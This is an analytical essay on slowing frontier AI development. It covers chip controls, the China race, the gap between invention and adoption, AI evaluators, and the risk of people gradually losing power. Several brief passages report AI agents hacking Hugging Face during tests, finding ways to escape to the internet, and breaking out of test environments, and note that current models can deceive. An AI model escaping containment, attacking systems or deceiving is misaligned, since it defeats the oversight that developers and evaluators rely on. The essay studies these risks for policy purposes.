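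So no law yet limits how fast AI can be developed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes one for the United States. Besides the 60 to 90 days, he wants mandatory tests before companies train or use a new frontier model, and he wants regulators to be able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi reasonably asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Two of Amodei's three reasons for opposing one, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, have nothing to do with rivals.

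In the adoption game, restraint depended on the chance of detecting a cheat and the size of the penalty. This plan is better designed than another joint statement because embedded evaluators would detect cheating and a law would penalize it. But detection is already weaker than Amodei promised. Thezvi reports that evaluators have started work but don't have an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

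A law that blocks models above some level of ability also needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the right word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and no model has seen it in training. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore miss progress from the same kind of training that OpenAI twice paused.

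### Chips as a point of control

Governments that want to control AI have one large advantage over those that tried to control spinning machines or encryption, because the most advanced AI depends on chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite photographs. Training such a model is therefore closer to enriching uranium, which requires scarce equipment and large facilities, than to copying software.

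There are also few leading AI companies, and most of the best-known ones are American, so one country's law could apply to them all at once. Hanson's point that someone, somewhere will build a technology is weakest in this situation.

The United States has used this power mainly against China, by restricting exports of advanced chips since 2022. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls and would benefit if they held back its Chinese competitors, credits the restrictions with part of the democracies' lead in computing power. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are only six or seven months behind. Some get smuggled American chips. They also learn from American models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't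 follow the American companies in this way.

That affects the most common objection to slowing down, that China would take the lead. If following American companies saves Chinese companies about seven months, then they slow down too when they have less to follow. If American companies hold back each new model for six extra months, their Chinese rivals have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap may stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk says this isn't pacing, because the American companies keep advancing in private.

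Limits on computing power would slow American companies down and reduce their lead. The loss could be smaller than it sounds, because each step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by log₁₀2, or about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own without losing its lead. This is the best reply so far to the claim that competition with China makes restraint impossible, but it is one analyst's forecast and depends heavily on how long Chinese companies would take to learn to make progress without a leader to follow.

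Controlling access to chips is a better way to limit who develops an AI ability first than who develops it later. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. So if the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and regulators watch every training run that costs more than $100 million, they have a little over two years before someone can train an equally capable model unnoticed.

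Open models shorten that time. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run or alter it, and nobody can take it back. In July a group of companies signed an open letter defending the practice. Anthropic didn't sign, although it says it has never asked for a ban, according to Willison (2026). A pause by American companies that didn't cover open models would stop the leaders and let everyone else catch up. That may be acceptable if the aim is to gain time to study the most powerful models, but not if it is to prevent anyone from getting a particular AI capability.

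### Invention is faster than adoption

All of this concerns how fast companies invent new models, but the economy changes only when people use them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor, separates invention from use. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool has diffused only when law firms in general have adopted it.

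Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if invention is fast. A model that does well in tests may not be reliable enough to sell, products take time to develop, and firms have to reorganise their work around them. Electricity is a good precedent. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until around 1920, because most of the gains came from redesigning the factory. If AI follows the same course, people will have decades to adapt and may not need to slow down invention.

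In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic in the United States has since brought in more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. But Mayo is one rich hospital in a field where mistakes have serious consequences, so its experience is weak evidence about call centres.

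Figures for the whole economy are more mixed. Census Bureau figures published in August 2026 show that the share of American firms reporting that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years, or in about three and a half if adoption follows an S-curve. Either would be much faster than the spread of electric motors, although the comparison is rough because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. McKinsey found in August that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

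Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that adoption lags far behind invention, but they are probably too optimistic if they expect AI adoption to take as long as electricity's did. Slow average adoption can also hide fast change for some people. If AI caused even part of the 19% employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs, it did so while fewer than a quarter of firms were using it.

Their argument is weakest where harm doesn't depend on diffusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hadn't spread, since they were running in OpenAI's own tests. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of AI. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produced most of the code at major AI companies. Hospitals may take 20 years to reorganise, but a company that builds AI can use its new model the same week, which speeds up invention.

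Governments can control AI's effects on jobs and wages more easily than they can control its development. A government can't easily stop another country from inventing a better model, but it can decide whether a machine may prescribe drugs, fly a plane or dismiss an employee in its own territory. It doesn't need a treaty to do this, and governments have licensed doctors and pilots for generations. A country that refuses too many uses will fall behind its competitors, but usually by only a percentage point or two a year.

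### What could a year or two achieve?

Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

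This complicates the case for delaying early. In the formal model of scaling up a new technology, harms become harder to fix once the technology is widespread, which favours delay at the start. If Amodei is right, the extra time is most useful later, when models are capable enough to study but not yet too widespread to fix. The frontier companies may be in that period now, but nobody knows how long it will last.

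Even very short pauses have achieved something, by the companies' own accounts. OpenAI says that in 11 days it found and fixed several ways for agents to escape to the internet. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which had found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said in October that they hadn't verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

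Laws take longer. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and Parliament didn't appoint factory inspectors until 1833. A two-year delay is about 3% of that time, but this percentage is a poor measure of how useful a delay would be, because Parliament didn't spend all 62 years drafting the Factory Act. For most of that time, hardly anyone with the power to pass it wanted to. If the mills had arrived two years later, the inspectors would probably have arrived two years later as well.

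Modern legislatures have started sooner. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine the makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. Some of the Act's rules for high-risk uses won't apply until 2028. New York's legislature passed its AI law in June 2025, and the law takes effect about a year and a half later. So a one- or two-year delay in new models is too short for a government starting from nothing, but long enough for a law already in progress to take effect before the models it was written for are released.

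A two-year pause in training AI models would do less for workers. Two years is long enough for a typist who loses her job to retrain as a dental hygienist, if she starts at once and somebody pays her rent, but not long enough to change what schools teach and wait for the pupils to grow up. The typist would gain more from slower adoption in her office than from a pause in training models at OpenAI, because existing models can already do much of her job.

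## Would AI weaken the means by which people shaped earlier transitions?

A typist who wants her employer to adopt AI more slowly has to make somebody listen. Nineteenth-century workers did this by striking, rioting and eventually voting. AI could make all of these less effective:

1. People gained influence over industrial economies partly because employers needed workers, armies needed soldiers and treasuries needed taxpayers.
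2. AI and robots could eventually do most of the work and the fighting, and the companies that own them could pay most of the taxes.
3. Employers and governments would then lose little by ignoring people who went on strike, refused to fight or had no wages to tax.
4. People would therefore lose influence just when they needed it to secure a share of what the machines produce.

It is less clear that AI would weaken voting, because a vote counts by law whether or not anyone needs the voter's work. But if AI replaced workers and soldiers, a government might ignore an election, and people who objected might no longer be able to stop the economy by striking or hope that soldiers would refuse orders.

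### Can workers still stop the work?

Needing workers does not by itself force anyone to treat them well. A reader commenting on *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether a fair exchange of labour for security is centuries old, and pointed to slavery and indentured servitude. American slaveholders depended on the labour of enslaved people but gave them no say. Workers gain influence from their labour only if they are free to withhold it, so the first premise is true only of places where they had won that freedom.

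The second premise is still a forecast. In the American payroll data, total employment has kept growing since ChatGPT came out, although employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI.

Partial automation can increase some workers' bargaining power. Suppose a port earns $1 million a day and employs 1,000 dockers, and new machines then do everything except operate the cranes, which takes 50 people with rare skills. A strike by those 50 would still cost the port $1 million a day, and 50 people are easier to organise than 1,000. The other 950 have lost their bargaining power, as the crane operators will once machines can replace them too. Until then, an economy that is 95% automated could still have a few very powerful unions, though they might not use their power to help other workers.

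### Why did the rich share the vote?

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson (2000) argue that the rich men who controlled parliaments let poorer men vote, even though those men could then tax them, because the rich feared revolution. They could calm a crowd by promising it money, but once the crowd had gone home they had no reason to keep paying. Giving the poor the vote made the promise believable, because the poor could then set the taxes.

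In their model, a revolution is possible in any given year with probability *q*. A poor person's yearly income is *l* without transfers from the rich and *a* with them, and each year counts for β times as much as the year before. If the rich keep power and pay only when a revolution threatens, a poor person in a threatening year can expect a total of

[*a* − β(1 − *q*)(*a* − *l*)]/(1 − β).

Suppose *l* is 50, *a* is 80 and β is 0.9. The total is 530 + 270*q*. If a revolution would give each poor person 70 a year forever, a revolution is worth 700 to them, so occasional payments prevent it only if *q* is above about 63%. Below that, the rich have to extend the vote, which is worth 800 to each poor person.

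Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich are less likely to share the vote if the threat of revolution is frequent, because the poor can then count on regular payments. They think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got Bismarck's insurance schemes instead of real democracy. For Britain, they quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". They also consider three rival explanations: changing values, competition between parties, and pressure from the middle class. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

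AI could reduce the value of a revolution by making it more likely to fail. If surveillance and armed drones cut that value from 70 a year to 55, the rich could prevent a revolution with occasional payments whenever *q* was above about 7%. If the value fell below 50, they wouldn't have to pay anything.

Most rich countries already have universal suffrage, though, and the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. Their own history of France includes an exception. All French men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. If AI makes repression easier, such reversals could become more common.

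The model supports only part of the wider argument. In it, the poor threaten to seize the rich's property but never strike, so the rich would have the same reason to share power in a fully automated country if people could still revolt. The model is therefore better evidence that control of force matters than that employers' need for workers matters.

### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a coup or a sudden takeover by AI. They argue that large social systems serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately direct them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, which limits how poorly they can serve people. AI could remove that need and thereby weaken people's ability to direct the systems.

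In the economy, companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and wages would shrink as a share of income. Companies make what their customers will pay for, so people with little to spend would have little influence over what gets made. Managers might also hand decisions to AI because competitors that did so were faster.

Culture depends on people too, since until recently they wrote all the songs, stories and political arguments. Ideas tend to spread less well when they badly harm the people who believe them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company, ideas might spread for other reasons, such as how well they hold attention. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because people also came up with many harmful ideas before AI.

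The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its orders. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had been ordered to fire on crowds mutinied instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. An automated security force might never mutiny. Laws could also become so complicated that only an AI could understand them, which would make them harder for citizens to use.

Each loss could cause others. Companies that earned most of the money could lobby for laws that let AI take over more jobs, and AI-written media could make those laws look natural. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might not break the cycle, because people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend on the companies for revenue and need the people less.

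The total influence people lose depends on how strongly one loss leads to the next. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every loss causes another half its size somewhere else. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 points. If each loss instead causes another at least as large, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the losses are connected, but to conclude that disempowerment becomes irreversible, they would need to show that the connection is this strong.

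Feedback could also reduce the losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. He calls them technologically deterministic because the people in them are onlookers who never organise against what is happening to them. If every loss in the example provoked resistance that won back half of it, and every gain provoked a backlash half its size, the total loss would be less than 7 points.

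*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to lost autonomy. It notes that no single AI system or event causes the outcome, so much of the prevention has to happen after AI is in use, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people can meet their needs. Testing models before release, which is central to most plans for pacing AI, would do little to reduce this risk.

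### Governments that live on oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future of automated work with today's rentier states. These states live largely on income from a natural resource, usually oil, so their governments don't need much from their people. Countries rich in resources often grow slowly and stay poor, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. This may be partly because a ruler who sells oil gains little by educating people whose earnings he doesn't need to tax.

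Drago and Laine think AI could give governments and companies everywhere the same incentive that oil does, but a stronger one, because oil runs out and needs people to pump it. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

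Oil money alone doesn't determine how a government treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, think oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.

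That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a ruler pays people because he fears them. But *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this fear might not protect people from a ruler with advanced AI. He could detect nearly every plot early and defeat an uprising with drones, and he could stop paying once the danger had passed.

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had an honest civil service and had been a stable democracy since 1905. Its national fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway's government still needed its people to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what a democracy does when it can manage without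 them.

The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. Drago and Laine also use the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals and is one of the world's poorest countries. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they don't give the government income that could replace taxes, and the country has been through terrible wars. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong complained that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much.

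Economists also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, cites experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway to reject the version of the curse in which an oil and gas boom necessarily crowds out manufacturing. Drago and Laine describe a different mechanism, in which rulers neglect their people, so Frankel's argument doesn't refute theirs, but it is a reason not to treat the curse as a law of economics.

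### Would owning capital be enough?

If wages disappeared, people could live on what they own. Laine argued in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI that can replace workers would entrench those who already have power. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money.

The decline of the British aristocracy is some evidence against this view. In 1780 aristocrats dominated Parliament and owned much of the country's land, which was then its most important form of capital. Industrialisation needed a great deal of investment, which landowners were well placed to provide. Some did well from coal and canals, but most of the growth was in new firms, many of which started small and reinvested their own profits. Landowners' share of national income roughly halved, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws.

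Owners can lose control of an economy while getting richer. Suppose that each time an economy doubles in size, existing owners capture 90% of the new wealth, in proportion to what they already have, and newcomers get the rest. The original owners' share then shrinks to 95% of its previous size with each doubling. After ten doublings, they own about 60% of the economy and are more than 600 times as rich as they were at the start. After 50 doublings, they own less than 8%.

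The newcomers in Britain were other people, and humanity as a whole would be diluted in this way only if the newcomers were AI systems. The law doesn't let software own property, and keeping that rule would keep formal ownership with people. But shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know the business better than they do, and supervising AI managers that worked faster than anyone could follow would be harder still. Property law also protects owners only while a government enforces it, and even the aristocrats, who kept most of their property, had to pay rising death duties from 1894.

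A more immediate problem is that most people own very little. Governments could give every citizen shares, but people who need cash tend to sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to investors who became very rich.

Public ownership avoids that because nobody can sell their part of the fund. At a 3% annual return, Norway's fund would pay each citizen about $9,000 a year, which is far less than a wage, although faster growth might raise returns. Citizens would also have to trust future governments to keep paying, so they would still need the vote even if the fund replaced their wages.

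Pensioners are the best evidence that votes can protect people whom no employer needs. They get a large share of public spending in most rich democracies. But workers have reasons to support them, since most workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, the owners of AI companies would be paying for everyone else, and they would have no such reason to support them.

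### Could AI give people more control?

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI might help people take charge of history for the first time. It describes physics, biological evolution and culture as forces that each produced the next without foresight. People can look ahead, but so far they have succeeded mainly at small and medium-sized projects, such as vaccination campaigns. The essay defines the "Choice Transition" as a shift after which deliberate decisions determine which new forces gain influence.

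To steer a large economic transition, a powerful enough person or group would have to understand where events are heading, care about the distant future and be able to coordinate. The world falls far short on all three, but AI might help with foresight and coordination.

People have repeatedly struggled to foresee where economic transitions would lead. An observer in London in 1720 could have predicted more mills but would have been unlikely to predict railways. Better forecasting would address this problem, but forecasts don't always make people cooperate. If two companies both learn that the winner of a race will take nearly everything, they have more reason to race.

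AI could also make bargaining easier. If 50 towns share a river, there are 1,225 pairs that might have something to negotiate, far too many for their mayors to meet about. AI agents acting for the towns could draft agreements for the mayors' approval. Two sides could even give their secrets to agents that negotiate and are then deleted, so that only the agreement gets out.

AI inspectors may be the most useful of these ideas, because agreements in the adoption game held only if cheats were likely enough to be caught. An AI inspector that could see everything a company did, but report only whether the company had broken the rules, might catch more cheats without revealing the trade secrets that AI companies now keep from outside evaluators. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which would be hard when AI agents have broken out of their own test environments.

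These are suggestions about what AI could do, and the essay doesn't show that AI already does any of them well enough to change how governments behave. Drago and Laine reply to the essay in *The Intelligence Curse*. They would welcome such tools and propose some of their own, but they expect AI to replace workers before the tools and the institutions to use them are ready. If they are right, developing the tools faster would help, which is a reason for differential technological development. The essay also raises the danger that competition between highly optimised AI businesses could leave less room to pursue anything except efficiency and growth.

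### Who would be choosing?

The Choice Transition doesn't have to put most people in charge. The essay says that a well-informed liberal democracy could do the steering, but so could a small group or AI systems. It lists job losses among the possible causes of the transition, because they could concentrate power, and a few powerful actors can coordinate more easily than millions. The job losses that Drago and Laine fear could therefore increase deliberate control over the economy while nearly everyone loses their share of it.

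| Who controls the economy | How it could happen | Is anyone steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Voters keep their power, and AI helps them foresee problems and reach agreements | Yes |
| A few people | Owners or rulers no longer need workers or soldiers | Yes |
| AI systems | People hand over decisions, or AI takes them | Possibly, towards goals that people may not share |
| Nobody | Competition between AI-run companies and states decides | No |

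The second row has precedents. Park steered South Korea's economy with little need for anyone's consent, and Mao redirected China's with disastrous results, partly because officials were afraid to tell him the truth. AI might give a future dictator accurate reports, which could prevent that kind of mistake but would also make him harder to remove.

Jedlička doubts that most people would accept any of this quietly. He points to the Luddites and the Captain Swing rioters, and expects highly skilled professionals to organise better than they did. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses. The army put down both movements, so his examples are less reassuring than he suggests, but they do show that people resist.

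Resistance is most likely to work while employers still need the people who resist. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios couldn't yet make good films and television without writers, and the union would have had much less bargaining power if it had waited until they could.

Temporary influence can also produce lasting rights. British workers won the vote in 1867, kept it after the unrest died down, and later used it to help get fairer employment laws. But employers still needed those workers, so we can't infer from their success how long a right lasts once its holders have lost their economic power.
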